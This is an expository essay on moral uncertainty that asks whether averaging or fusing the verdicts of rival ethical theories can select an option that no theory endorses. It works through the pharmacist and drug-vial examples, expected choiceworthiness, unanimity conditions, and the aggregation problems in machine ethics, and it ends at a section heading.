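# When conflicting moral judgements are averaged or fused: can the verdict be one that no ethical theory endorses?

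## Why anyone combines the judgements of rival moral theories

Moral theories are general accounts of which acts are right and which are wrong. Under utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Its best-known rivals are theories of duty, under which some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. Philosophers have not settled which theory is true, and most decisions cannot wait until they do. Some people therefore combine the theories' judgements of the available options, using a rule that produces either one number per option (a fused score) or a single choice (a fused verdict).

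According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Catholic theologians argued in the seventeenth century over how to act when unsure which moral principle holds. Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The modern debate grew after Ted Lockhart published *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* in 2000, and it now includes researchers who want machines to make acceptable moral decisions.

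Suppose a pharmacist has promised twelve doses of a medicine to a clinic. Before she sends them, an illness breaks out in the next town, where the same doses would save more lives. She can keep her promise in full, send everything to the town, or send nine doses to the clinic and three to the town's patients in the greatest danger. A duty-based theory and a consequence-based theory each score these options from 0 to 100.

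| Option | Duty-based theory | Consequence-based theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise in full | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Send everything to the town | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Split the doses | 70 | 80 | 75 |

She should keep her promise under the duty-based theory but break it under the consequence-based theory. Averaging the two theories' judgements favours splitting the doses, which is not the best option under either theory. If only the best option is right, splitting the doses is wrong under both.

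The rest of the discussion addresses two questions. The first is whether a combination of moral theories can yield a verdict that none of them endorses and, if so, whether that is an objection to combining them. The second is what the 75 measures.

The two columns stand for two large families of moral theories. Consequentialist theories, such as utilitarianism, judge an act by how good its results are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes deontological theories as theories about which choices morality requires, forbids or permits. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, distinguishes the two families by asking whether someone should do one act of a bad kind now to prevent several acts of the same kind later. A consequentialist who thinks broken promises are bad in themselves will break one to prevent five, but a deontologist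 with a rule against breaking promises will not. Virtue ethics, another family, starts from the kind of person one is and should be.

### What a theory can deliver

The table assumes that each theory supplies numbers, but many theories do not. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, the philosophers MacAskill and Ord (2018) use the literature's usual term, choiceworthiness, for what a theory assesses. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, all things considered. For most purposes, they count an option as permissible on a theory when no available option is more choiceworthy, and as wrong otherwise. They add that choiceworthiness need not be a quantity.

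The simplest moral theories only sort options into permissible and wrong, which Tarsney calls binary structure in *Vive la Différence?*. His example is an extreme libertarianism on which morality consists entirely of prohibitions that one may never violate, and every act that violates none of them is as good as any other. He also thinks it plausible that this sorting is the only thing every moral theory must provide, since moral theories are meant to guide choice. On that view, rankings and amounts are optional.

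Other theories only rank options. In the interpretation of Immanuel Kant's ethics given in *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. Any numbers in the right order represent such a ranking equally well. In still other theories, some pairs of options cannot be ranked at all.

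The richest theories give amounts. MacAskill and colleagues explain where the amounts can come from, using a device from decision theory, the formal study of choice under risk. Take a form of utilitarianism on which saving one person for certain is exactly as choiceworthy as a 50 per cent chance of saving two people and a 50 per cent chance of saving no one. Then the step from saving none to saving one must be the same size as the step from one to two. Judgements about gambles have turned a ranking into a measurement. The technical name for the result is an interval scale, and it works like temperature: the ratios between differences are real, while the zero and the size of the unit are a matter of convention. If a set of scores v represents the theory, so does kv + c, for any positive k and any c. (With a natural zero as well, the scale is a ratio scale, and c drops out.)

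The method works only if the theory's judgements about gambles meet certain conditions. One condition, continuity, is that for any good, middling and bad option, a gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as choiceworthy as the middling one at some probability. MacAskill and colleagues note that Kant's ethics violates continuity.

These distinctions affect which option wins in the pharmacist's case. Suppose the duty-based theory only ranks the options: keep the promise, then split, then send everything away. Changing the split's 70 in the table to 10 would preserve that order, but the split would then average 45 and lose to both alternatives. Suppose instead that both theories only classify options, with 1 for permissible and 0 for wrong. The split scores 0 on each theory and cannot win. It won in the original table only because the table contained amounts, and someone had to assign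 those amounts for the duty-based theory.

Absolute duties are the hardest to put on a numerical scale. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) cites the traditional Roman Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, and contrasts it with constraints that give way when nothing else will avert a catastrophe. A theory made up of absolute prohibitions naturally sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and does little more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Kantian ethics here too, because an act either satisfies or violates the Categorical Imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, and Kant doesn't say that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. MacAskill and his co-authors find a ranking in Kant, which is more than a simple division into permitted and forbidden, but neither reading provides the numbers needed to take an average.

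Constraints that can be overridden are easier to score. According to the encyclopedia, if a theory forbids killing an innocent person except to save a thousand or more, one can model it by making a killing a thousand times as bad as a failure to save. Tarsney accepts that deontologists who are not absolutists can do this, but thinks it gives up most of what was distinctive about their view. The pharmacist's score of 70 is a number of this kind. It presupposes that keeping three-quarters of a promise is much better than ignoring it, which a strict believer in promises would deny.

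Even two theories that both give amounts may lack a common unit. An interval scale permits multiplying the duty column by ten, and nothing in either theory rules this out. Keeping the promise then wins, with an average of 500 against 390 for the split.

### Four occasions for combining

Most combinations are weighted sums. Each theory gets a multiplier, its weight, and the fused score of an option is

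fused score = (weight of theory 1 × score on theory 1) + (weight of theory 2 × score on theory 2) + …

If the pharmacist gives the duty-based theory a weight of 0.6 and the consequence-based theory 0.4, keeping the promise scores 60, sending everything to the town scores 40, and the split scores 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 74. Tarsney defines an aggregation rule, the general name for such a procedure, as one that takes in several assessments with "probabilities or other weights attached". The weights need not be probabilities, because the same calculation is used in at least four different situations, and the 0.6 means something different in each.

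The philosophical literature is mostly about a single person who does not know which moral theory is true. Her weights are credences, which are her degrees of confidence, from 0 to 1, that each theory is correct. MacAskill and Ord describe Michael, who has £20 and could buy either a restaurant meal or bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria. He knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but he does not know how much he owes to distant strangers, and he could not find out by learning more about malaria.

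MacAskill and colleagues think such doubt is reasonable because ethics is hard, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are overconfident in general. They cite psychological research in which subjects who said they were 98 per cent certain were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that extending this finding to ethics is an inference, since nobody can check moral opinions against known answers.

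Doubt about which moral theory is true does not by itself show that a person should let the less likely theories influence her. MacAskill and Ord argue that she should, using the example of Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. Jane thinks it likely that animal welfare has no moral value, which would make the choice morally indifferent. But she gives some credence to the view that it does matter, which would make the risotto better. Nothing counts in favour of the foie gras, so ordering it looks like a mistake even if the view she thinks likelier is true. The example gives her a reason to consult both theories. Because the risotto is permissible on every theory she takes seriously, however, the example leaves open what she should do when the theories favour different options.

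Philosophers describe the kind of mistake Jane would make as choosing an option that is not "appropriate", because they reserve "wrong" for the verdicts of individual theories. An option is appropriate if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs would choose it. An act can be appropriate for someone and still be wrong on the true theory, just as a sensible bet can lose. On the best-known proposal, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, the appropriate option is the one with the highest credence-weighted sum. The 74 is then an expected value, like 3.5 for the roll of a die. The pharmacist believes that the choiceworthiness of splitting the doses is either 70 or 80, and is unsure which, but she does not believe that it is 74.

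Another person may have no such doubts. She thinks that promises and saving lives both matter, and that in this case promises matter somewhat more, so her 0.6 measures importance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a theory of this kind, on which one should maximize a weighted sum of welfare and beauty. Someone certain of that theory still needs the weights, whereas someone who became certain of utilitarianism would set her credence in every rival to zero. For the person who weighs considerations, splitting the doses is the right act, and her own theory endorses it. Views on which duties have different strengths work similarly.

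These two cases are easy to confuse, partly because of how philosophers write. MacAskill and Ord allow the "theories" in their framework to be mere considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. They mean considerations whose truth is in doubt, so the weight is still a credence. But a reader who sees "duty, 0.6" in a table cannot tell whether its author doubts that duty matters or is sure that it matters to that degree.

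Groups also combine judgements because their members disagree, even when no member is uncertain. Suppose that three of five ministers accept the duty-based theory, that two accept the consequence-based one, and that none of them is in any doubt. The 0.6 is now a share of votes. It would change if one minister lost her seat, but a refutation of the majority's theory would not change it unless a minister was persuaded. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2023) describes proposals of this sort for machines. One is to model several people's moral values and let the models vote on the options, and another is to use only the values that everyone shares. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to treating the outcome as the moral view of society, because there is no single aggregate view to find. A different voting rule or electorate may give a different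 outcome. A group's fused score is therefore a tally, and whether anyone should accept it depends on how fair the procedure was.

Finally, people combine moral judgements when they design machines. A designer feeds the judgements of several theories into a program, which returns one score. Any of the kinds of weight described so far can appear, sometimes all in one system. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) distinguish three operations that designers conflate: combining the values at stake in a decision, combining possibilities under uncertainty, and combining the preferences of different people. Their formula for uncertainty has the same form as the pharmacist's sum. It takes an option's value for each pairing of a moral perspective with a possible context, multiplies that value by the probability of the pairing, and adds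 up the results.

Baum and Slavkovik's running example is a system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a historic war picture of a naked child. In one version, the system counts the considerations in favour of each option. Removal gets one point, for protecting children. Leaving the picture up gets two, because it is in the public domain and because it is a historical document. They then vary the rule that turns scores into permissions. If an option needs two favourable points, only leaving the picture up is permissible. If a single unfavourable point rules an option out, there may be no permissible option. The considerations are the same under both rules, so a fused score does not by itself settle what a machine may do.

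The pharmacist can say whether her 0.6 reports her confidence or her sense of what matters, but a program's 0.6 may be a programmer's credence, a share of survey respondents, or a measure of reliability, such as how often one theory's judgements have matched those of human raters. The multiplication is the same in every case, so a user who sees only the result, 74, cannot tell what the weight meant.

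## What it means for no theory to endorse a verdict, and when it can happen

Fused scores give a ranking of the options and a winner, and may come with a judgement about which options are permissible or an explanation of the choice. Here, a theory endorses whichever of these follow from it. A theory can endorse the winner without endorsing the score, so anyone who complains that no theory endorses a verdict needs to say which part of the verdict they mean.

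### Five things a theory might not endorse

The exact score matters least. Suppose an act scores 1 on one theory and 0.1 on another. The average, 0.55, matches neither score, just as the pharmacist's 74 matched neither theory's score for the split. But the average of two different numbers always lies between them, so objecting to 0.55 on this ground would mean objecting to averages in general.

Averaging can also produce a ranking that no theory endorses. Suppose options X, Y and Z score 100, 20 and 0 on one theory, and 60, 0 and 100 on another. The averages are 80, 10 and 50, which gives the order X, Z, Y. The first theory's order is X, Y, Z and the second's is Z, X, Y, so neither endorses the whole ranking. But someone who only has to pick one option will pick X, which the first theory ranks best.

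It is more troubling when no theory ranks the winner best, as with the pharmacist's split. If all the theories are maximizing, meaning that they permit only their top-ranked options, the winner is also wrong under every one of them. Other theories permit some options that are not the best, so they may permit the winner.

Finally, a theory can endorse an act but not the reasons given for it. Suppose the pharmacist owes a colleague £50. She should repay it under the duty-based theory because she promised to, and under the consequence-based theory because the colleague needs the money more. If the reason given is that repaying had the highest average score, neither theory endorses that reason.

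MacAskill and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a person must press one of two buttons. She knows only that both acts are right on one theory, while on the other A is right and B is wrong. They think it rational for her to press A, and both theories permit that. But she has no idea what would make B wrong, so the only reason she can give is that A carries no risk of wrongdoing. By contrast, in another of their examples, two theories of virtue disagree about whether machismo is a virtue or a vice, but both count compassion as a virtue. The compassionate act is right under both theories, and for the same reason.

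### A winner that is wrong under both theories

MacAskill and Ord give a case in which the winning option is not the best one under either theory. Susan, a doctor, has two dying patients, a human, Anne, and a chimpanzee, Charlotte, and only one vial of a drug. If Anne gets all of it, she will survive with a disability, at half the welfare she would have if healthy. If Charlotte gets all of it, she will recover completely. If Susan splits it, both will survive at slightly less than half of full welfare. Susan is certain that one should simply add up welfare. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as human welfare, and she has no time to find out more.

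| Option | Welfare (Anne, Charlotte) | Value if chimpanzees do not count | Value if they count fully | Expectation at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all to Anne | 50, 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B: split the drug | 49, 49 | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| C: all to Charlotte | 0, 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

B has the highest expectation by a wide margin, but A is best if chimpanzees do not count, and C is best if they do. Both of Susan's theories are maximizing, so she knows before she acts that B is wrong under each of them. MacAskill and Ord describe B as slightly wrong on both views, whereas A and C are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. They argue that B is still the appropriate choice, but the arithmetic does not depend on whether they are right.

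The result does not depend on Susan being evenly divided. Let p be her credence that chimpanzee welfare counts fully. The expectations are then:

A = 50

B = 49(1 − p) + 98p = 49 + 49p

C = 100p

B beats A when 49 + 49p is greater than 50, or when p is above 1/49 (about 2 per cent). B beats C when 49 + 49p is greater than 100p, or when p is below 49/51 (about 96 per cent). Splitting the drug would therefore win whether Susan was 95 per cent sure that chimpanzees do not count or 95 per cent sure that they count fully.

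The range is this wide because the split falls only 2 per cent short of the best option under either theory. Philosophers call an option a hedging option if no theory ranks it best but every theory ranks it close to the top. A less generous split would win over a narrower range. At 40 units of welfare for each patient, it would win for credences between 25 and 67 per cent; at 34 units, only between about 47 and 52 per cent; and at 33 or fewer, never. With the 34-unit split, Susan would give up roughly a third of the achievable value whichever theory was true, so a winning option can be far from the best on every theory.

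When there are two theories, a simple test shows whether an option that neither ranks best can win. On a graph with one theory's scores on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, each option is a point, and a straight line joins the two theories' favourites. If the option lies above the line, it beats both favourites at some pair of positive weights. If it lies on or below the line, some mixture of the two favourites does at least as well on both theories, and no weights can make the option the outright winner. In Susan's case, scores on the line add up to 100, and B lies above it because its scores add up to 147. The pharmacist's favourites lie on the same line. Her split is above it with scores of 70 and 80, but below it with scores of 10 and 80.

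All these figures assume that a unit of Anne's welfare has the same value under both of Susan's theories, and they depend on exactly how good the compromise is. Field's *Recklessness and Uncertainty* examines Jackson cases, named after Frank Jackson's example of a doctor choosing between three drugs. In these cases, an agent ought to choose an option she knows is not the best, because any other choice would be reckless. In one of Field's examples, a patient wants a doctor to amputate a healthy leg that feels alien to him. Amputating respects his autonomy but harms him, while refusing and keeping him under surveillance does the reverse. Referring him for psychiatric therapy is the safe option, since it would probably relieve some of his symptoms.

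Field represents the general pattern by giving each extreme option a value of either +100 or −100 and the safe option a value of 0. With these numbers, a weighted sum never favours the safe option, because all three options average 0 at equal credence and one of the extremes wins at any other credence. Recommending the safe option here therefore requires some aversion to risk as well as an average. In Jackson's original case the average is enough, because the patient has a minor skin complaint and the possible outcomes besides partial relief are a complete cure and death.

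An option can also be certain to be wrong when only one moral theory is being considered. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, discuss a well-known case in which a hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Blocking the correct shaft saves them all, blocking the other kills them all, and blocking neither kills ten. The expected number of survivors is 50 for blocking either shaft and 90 for blocking neither. Yet blocking neither is certain to be wrong in one sense, because blocking the correct shaft would have been better.

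Philosophers disagree about whether "wrong" is the right word here. Smith, in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, describes an argument by Michael Zimmerman that starts from a similar drug case. A conscientious person does not deliberately do what she believes to be wrong, and a conscientious doctor would prescribe the safe drug. But if the right act is whichever one is in fact best, the safe drug is certain to be wrong. Zimmerman concludes, as Field reports, that the safe option is the right one. A consequentialist can say the same about the miners by judging acts on their prospects given the evidence, which makes blocking neither shaft the best act under a single theory. This change doesn't resolve Susan's case, because she already knows what each option would do to Anne and Charlotte, so A remains best under one of her theories and C under the other.

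### Two limits on weighted sums

If every weight is positive, the results of a weighted sum are limited in two ways, both easy to prove.

Suppose that every theory ranks X above Y. Then X's fused score is higher than Y's. To see this, write the difference between the fused scores as

(weight of theory 1 × X's lead over Y on theory 1) + (weight of theory 2 × X's lead over Y on theory 2) + …

Every lead and every weight is positive, so the total is positive. The proof uses only the sign of each lead, not its size. It therefore holds whatever the weights stand for, and even if a theory's numbers are badly assigned, as long as they are in the right order. It also holds if some theories rank X and Y equally, as long as at least one ranks X higher, because a lead of zero adds nothing. MacAskill and Ord adopt this stronger version as a principle of choice, which they call Dominance. The advice that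 Jane should order the risotto rests on this principle.

If there are only two options, X and Y, and X wins or ties for first place, then at least one theory ranks X best or joint best. If none did, every theory would rank Y above X, and by the previous proof Y would have the higher fused score. So a winner that no theory ranks best requires at least three options. With two, the only new verdict a weighted sum can produce is a tie between options that no theory ranks equally.

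Susan's case shows how adding a third option can leave the winning option without any theory's endorsement. If she had equal credence in the two views and could choose only between A and B, B would win, and it would be the best option on the view that chimpanzees count fully. If she could choose only between B and C, B would win again, and it would be the best option on the view that they do not count. When all three options are available, B still wins with an expectation of 73.5, but C is better on the first view and A is better on the second.

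### Two unanimity conditions

It seems reasonable to require that a combination never contradict what all the combined theories agree on. In Susan's case, this requirement turns out to contain two different conditions:

- **Pairwise unanimity:** if every theory ranks X above Y, the combination must rank X above Y.
- **Unanimity about wrongness:** if an option is wrong under every theory, the combination must not select it.

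Weighted sums with positive weights always satisfy pairwise unanimity, as the first proof shows, but they can violate unanimity about wrongness, as the drug case shows. This can happen because, under a maximizing theory, an option is wrong whenever a better one is available, and the theories may differ on which option is better. Both of Susan's theories imply that some option is better than splitting the drug, but no single option ranks above splitting it under both.

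Some rules satisfy both conditions in her case. One is My Favourite Option, which chooses whatever is most likely to be permissible. It amounts to a weighted sum in which each theory gives a permissible option 1 and a wrong one 0, with credences as the weights. At equal credence, A and C score 0.5 and B scores 0. An option that is wrong under every theory therefore loses to any option that some theory permits, but the rule ignores how wrong each option is.

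Someone who wants to keep the amounts might instead use the ordinary weighted sum but strike out any option that is wrong under every theory. Under that rule, adding an option that Susan does not take can change her choice. Suppose her credence that chimpanzees count fully is 40 per cent, so that A scores 50, B 68.6 and C 40. If only A and B are available, she chooses B and splits the drug, which one of her theories ranks best. If C is also available, B is wrong under both theories and is struck out. A scores higher than C, so she gives everything to Anne. She has switched from B to A because of an option that scores lower than either. Anyone who defends this rule has to explain why adding C should change her choice.

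A weaker condition avoids this problem by requiring only that a combination must not select an option that is wrong under every theory if there is another option that every theory permits. Weighted sums of maximizing theories always meet this condition, because in such cases every theory ranks the permitted option above the wrong one.

MacAskill and colleagues draw a similar distinction for individuals. They reject the principle that a morally conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, because Susan would break it by splitting the drug. They accept instead that such a person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong *rather than something she believes to be right*. If Susan's credences are equal, she doesn't break this principle, because she has no belief about which act is right.

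They call the second principle uncontroversial, but it fits less well with weighted sums than they suggest. Suppose Susan is 96 per cent confident that chimpanzees do not count. She is then 96 per cent confident that giving everything to Anne is right, and she is certain that splitting the drug is wrong. Splitting still wins, by 50.96 to 50. If 96 per cent confidence is enough for belief, then by following the sum she does what she believes to be wrong instead of something she believes to be right. A higher standard for belief would not remove every such conflict. If the split gave each patient 49.9 units, it would win even when she was 99.7 per cent confident that giving everything to Anne was right. To keep both the principle and the sum, we would have to say that she believes an act to be right only when she is certain of it.

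### Theories that permit second best, or nothing at all

So far "wrong" has meant "not the best available", but some theories, such as satisficing ones, permit any option that is good enough. Suppose both of Susan's theories permit whatever achieves at least 90 per cent of the best available value. Splitting the drug (B) achieves 98 per cent under each. Giving everything to Anne achieves only half if chimpanzees count fully, and giving everything to Charlotte achieves nothing if they do not count. B, which was wrong under both theories, is now the only option permissible under both, although the scores are unchanged and neither theory ranks it best.

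Many people also believe in supererogation, or going beyond what duty requires. Kaczmarek and Lloyd imagine that you could stop a runaway trolley from killing five strangers by putting your legs in its path and losing them. Under common-sense morality, you may do this or refuse. Suppose you are confident of that view but give some credence to a more demanding one, under which refusing would be seriously wrong. If the two options are equally choiceworthy according to common-sense morality, then under Dominance any positive credence in the demanding view, even 1 per cent, makes sacrificing your legs the only appropriate choice.

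Both theories permit the winner in this case, but common-sense morality does not endorse excluding the alternative. Kaczmarek and Lloyd find that exclusion implausible when someone is confident that she may refuse, and they attribute it to using a single number for each option. They distinguish how strongly reasons require an act from how strongly they justify it. An act is permissible if the reasons for it justify it at least as strongly as the reasons for any alternative require that alternative. In their illustration, the reasons for rescuing the five have requiring and justifying strengths of 5, while the reasons for refusing have a requiring strength of ½ and a justifying strength of 10. Refusing is permissible because 10 exceeds 5, and rescuing is permissible because 5 exceeds ½. A single score per option cannot represent this, because two options would both rank highest only if their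 scores happened to tie.

In reply to the general worry, MacAskill and Ord say that on most accounts of supererogation, the permissible options are all equally choiceworthy and differ in some other respect, such as how praiseworthy they are. For someone who rejects those accounts, they suggest a separate theory on which several options can be appropriate, some more so than others. That theory would remove the exclusion, but the weighted sum alone would no longer determine which options are appropriate.

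Other theories set a fixed standard that does not depend on what else is available. If one averages the standards along with the scores, an option that is wrong under every theory is also wrong under the combined theory, because its average score is below the average standard. Suppose an option must reach 60 to be permissible if chimpanzees do not count, and 120 if they do. All three of Susan's options are then wrong under both theories. Splitting the drug still has the highest expected score, 73.5, but this is below the average standard of 90. The combined theory would therefore rank it first but classify it as wrong, as both original theories do.

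When every theory forbids every option, no rule for choosing can satisfy unanimity about wrongness, because the person has to do something. The condition is reasonable only where at least one theory permits at least one option. When theories forbid every option, two options are also enough to produce a verdict that no theory endorses. For example, someone who has promised to be in two places at once can keep only one promise, and under a strict theory of promising it is wrong to break either. If she combines two such theories, the winning option will be at least joint best under one of them but wrong under both.

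## The case for hedging: an option every theory calls wrong can be the right choice under uncertainty

A doctor can be certain that a drug is not the best one for her patient and still be right to prescribe it. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, Susan is treating a man called Greg, who has either condition A or condition C. She thinks the two equally likely and has no way to find out more. Drug A completely cures condition A but kills anyone with condition C, and drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost completely cures both. If a complete cure scores 100, an almost complete cure 95 and death 0, her choice looks like this:

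| Drug | Greg has condition A | Greg has condition C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Suppose Greg in fact has condition C. In one sense Susan ought to give him drug C, since it would cure him. But as far as she can tell, drug C is as likely to kill him as to cure him, so choosing it would be reckless. She should prescribe drug B, although she knows that one of the other drugs would do him more good.

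MacAskill and Ord credit the example to Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991), a paper on whether consequentialists can justify favouring friends and family. They also point to a similar example by Donald Regan (1980). Two people each decide whether to push a button, and neither knows what the other will do. The result is worth 10 if both push or neither does, and 0 if only one does. One of them also has a third choice, overriding, which makes the result worth 9 whatever the other person does. If he thinks the other person is equally likely to push or not, pushing and not pushing are each worth 5 on average, so he should override. Yet overriding is never the best option, because matching the other person's choice would be worth 10. No lives are at stake in this example, so the case for the safe option doesn't depend on a special aversion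 to killing.

MacAskill and Ord conclude that some norms must depend on what a person believes. Susan cannot follow the advice "Do what actually has the best consequences", because she doesn't know which drug would have them. They think moral doubt also calls for norms that depend on belief. When Susan has to divide one vial between Anne and the chimpanzee Charlotte, she knows all the relevant facts and her doubt is moral, so telling her to do what is right given her factual beliefs doesn't help her either.

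### The rule and its conditions

MacAskill and Ord defend a rule called maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). It uses the weighted sum from the pharmacist's case, which is credence times choiceworthiness, added up over the theories. An option is appropriate if and only if no available option has a higher total. They defend MEC only when every theory in which the person has credence gives amounts of choiceworthiness and those amounts can be compared between theories. If either condition fails, the total is undefined and the person needs another rule. Whether such comparisons are ever possible is disputed. MacAskill and Ord don't require exact credences, and they believe a modified version of the rule could handle vague ones.

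To use MEC, a person has to judge whether the gap between two options is larger on one theory than on another, but she doesn't need to know whether either option is good or bad in absolute terms. Adding 1,000 to every option's score on one theory raises all the totals equally, so the same option still wins.

### From doubt about facts to doubt about morality

Kaczmarek and Lloyd set out the main argument for maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). The first premise is that moral uncertainty should be handled in the same way as factual uncertainty. The second is that the right way to handle factual uncertainty is to maximize expected value. The conclusion is that the right way to handle moral uncertainty is MEC. They add that few people object to expected value in cases like the trapped miners, but that extending it to morality is more controversial.

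MacAskill and Ord defend the first premise by pointing out that we are uncertain about many kinds of things. We can be unsure about biology or history, and about things that could have been otherwise or things that could not. They argue that because we use the same theory of rational choice in all these cases, making an exception for moral claims would be arbitrary.

One possible reason for an exception is that moral truths, if there are any, are necessary truths, so it seems odd to speak of a chance that utilitarianism is true as we speak of a chance of rain. MacAskill and Ord reply with an example from mathematics. Suppose someone offers you a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of pi is a 7. That digit could not have been different, but unless you have worked it out, you should give each of the ten possibilities a credence of 0.1. A fair price for the bet is then $1, assuming that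 each dollar matters equally to you. Perhaps an ideal reasoner would already know the digit, but people who don't know it still have to decide what to pay.

Their other example is Sophie, a diner who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or about which capacities make something a person in the morally relevant sense. If the two kinds of doubt called for different treatment, she might have to find out which kind she had before she could order, and it could even be worth spending a lot of money to do so. MacAskill and Ord think this would be bizarre, since either way she is unsure whether chickens are persons.

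These examples show that we can weigh a claim by its probability even when it concerns a necessary truth or a moral question. They are less helpful for deciding what to multiply the probability by. The bet is in dollars, and a dollar is worth the same whatever the digit turns out to be. Sophie has already decided how bad it would be to eat a person, and is unsure only whether chickens fall under the rule. Someone torn between utilitarianism and a theory of duties is also unsure how much is at stake. The analogy is therefore most convincing when the theories share most of their content, as Susan's two theories do. Both add up welfare, and they differ only on whether to include Charlotte's.

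### Choosing an option without accepting a theory

MEC has two main rivals that ignore the size of the stakes: My Favourite Theory, which follows the theory you find most credible, and My Favourite Option, which selects whatever is most likely to be permissible. MacAskill and Ord test both on the case of a person who is 51 per cent confident that harming people is no worse than allowing them to come to harm. She can seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. Refusing would be slightly wrong on the view she thinks more likely, but going ahead would be gravely wrong on the other. MacAskill and Ord think it would be reckless to go ahead because of a difference of two percentage points, as both rivals recommend.

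In that case MEC selects refusing, which is still the best option on one of her theories. In Susan's choice between Anne and Charlotte, none of her theories ranks splitting the vial best. At equal credence, both rivals allow her to give the whole vial to either patient and rule out splitting it. MacAskill and Ord think splitting it is plainly the appropriate choice. If they are right, this one case refutes every rule that always selects an option some theory ranks best. The argument therefore depends on whether we share their judgement about Susan.

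They offer some support for it from a case that involves no moral theories. Rebecca thinks a good life is equally likely to be a pleasant one or one full of self-realization. She could live for pleasure, live in dedicated seclusion, or take a middle path on which she gives up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. The middle path seems sensible, although it is not the best life on either view.

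The example is part of MacAskill and Ord's reply to the philosopher Brian Weatherson, who thinks this kind of reasoning gives poor advice about our own interests. Weatherson imagines Bob, who is on his way home and could stop at an art gallery. The art is beautiful, but Bob wouldn't enjoy it. He thinks appreciating beauty probably isn't good for him in itself, but he isn't certain. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by walking on. MacAskill and Ord answer that Bob could spend the dull hour in the gallery on something he enjoys instead. If he had two equally long routes home, and one passed great buildings he had never seen, they think he should take that one.

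Rebecca's case is less decisive than it looks. Many readers will think that pleasure and self-realization both make a life go well. For them the middle path is the best life, so their approval of it isn't evidence about how to choose under uncertainty. The same problem affects the case of Anne and Charlotte. If chimpanzee welfare counts for half as much as human welfare, the three options are worth 50, 73.5 and 50, the same as their expected values when Susan is evenly divided. So anyone who thinks that chimpanzees count for something, but for less than humans, already has a moral theory that favours splitting the drug. Susan doesn't have that theory, because she is certain that chimpanzees count either fully or not at all. A better test would use two theories with no credible position between them.

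The coincidence also bears on MacAskill and Ord's argument against the philosopher Jacob Ross. For Ross, the central question of moral uncertainty is which theories are worthy of acceptance, where accepting a theory means aiming to choose whatever it would recommend. MacAskill and Ord reply that for Susan there is "no moral theory that she should accept", because splitting the drug is wrong under both of the theories she considers. They say the question is which option is appropriate. Susan could get the same result by accepting, in Ross's sense, the half-weight theory. But she would have to follow a theory that she is sure is false, and a different one each time her credences changed.

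### Two senses of "ought"

Splitting the drug can be certainly wrong and still be what Susan ought to do, on the usual account, because "ought" has two senses. What you objectively ought to do depends on what is true, whether or not you know it, while what you subjectively ought to do depends on your beliefs. Kaczmarek and Lloyd say that you objectively ought to block the shaft that the miners are in, but subjectively shouldn't even try, because you would be guessing. Susan's advisers use moral theories to judge what would be right, and MEC is for someone who has to act without knowing which theory is true.

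Most defenders of MEC take its "ought" to be one of rationality. MacAskill and Ord stress this because two critics, Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, assume that an "ought" that depends on moral uncertainty would be a moral one, and attack the idea on that basis. Tarsney, in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, also argues that rationality can require hedging. He relies on the enkratic conception of rationality, on which the requirements of practical rationality derive from an agent's beliefs about the value of her options. On this conception, Susan would be irrational if she believed that two of her options might be terrible and a third could not be, but ignored those beliefs.

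The distinction removes the contradiction. "Drug C is best for Greg" and "Susan should prescribe drug B" can both be true, and so can the corresponding claims about Anne and Charlotte. But the two cases differ. A consequentialist can judge acts by their prospects, which makes drug B the right one for Greg but doesn't help with Anne and Charlotte. If anything endorses splitting the vial, it must be something other than the theories Susan is unsure about.

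If this something is a moral principle, then at least one moral theory, in a broad sense, endorses the fused verdict. But Susan could doubt that principle as well, and would then need a further rule for handling her doubt. If it is instead a principle of rationality, the verdict still has no moral endorsement, and someone could ask why a conscientious person should follow that principle when doing so means acting in a way she knows to be wrong.

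The best answer available to MacAskill and Ord is that wrongness comes in degrees. A person who cares about how wrongly she acts has a moral reason to accept a small wrong, such as splitting the drug, to avoid an even chance of an enormous one. Her motive comes from the theories themselves, even though neither recommends splitting. Someone who cares only about whether she acts wrongly has no such reason, because splitting is certain to be wrong, while either of the other options has an even chance of being right. So the appeal to two senses of "ought" answers the objection only for people who think wrongness comes in degrees.

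### When more than one act is permissible

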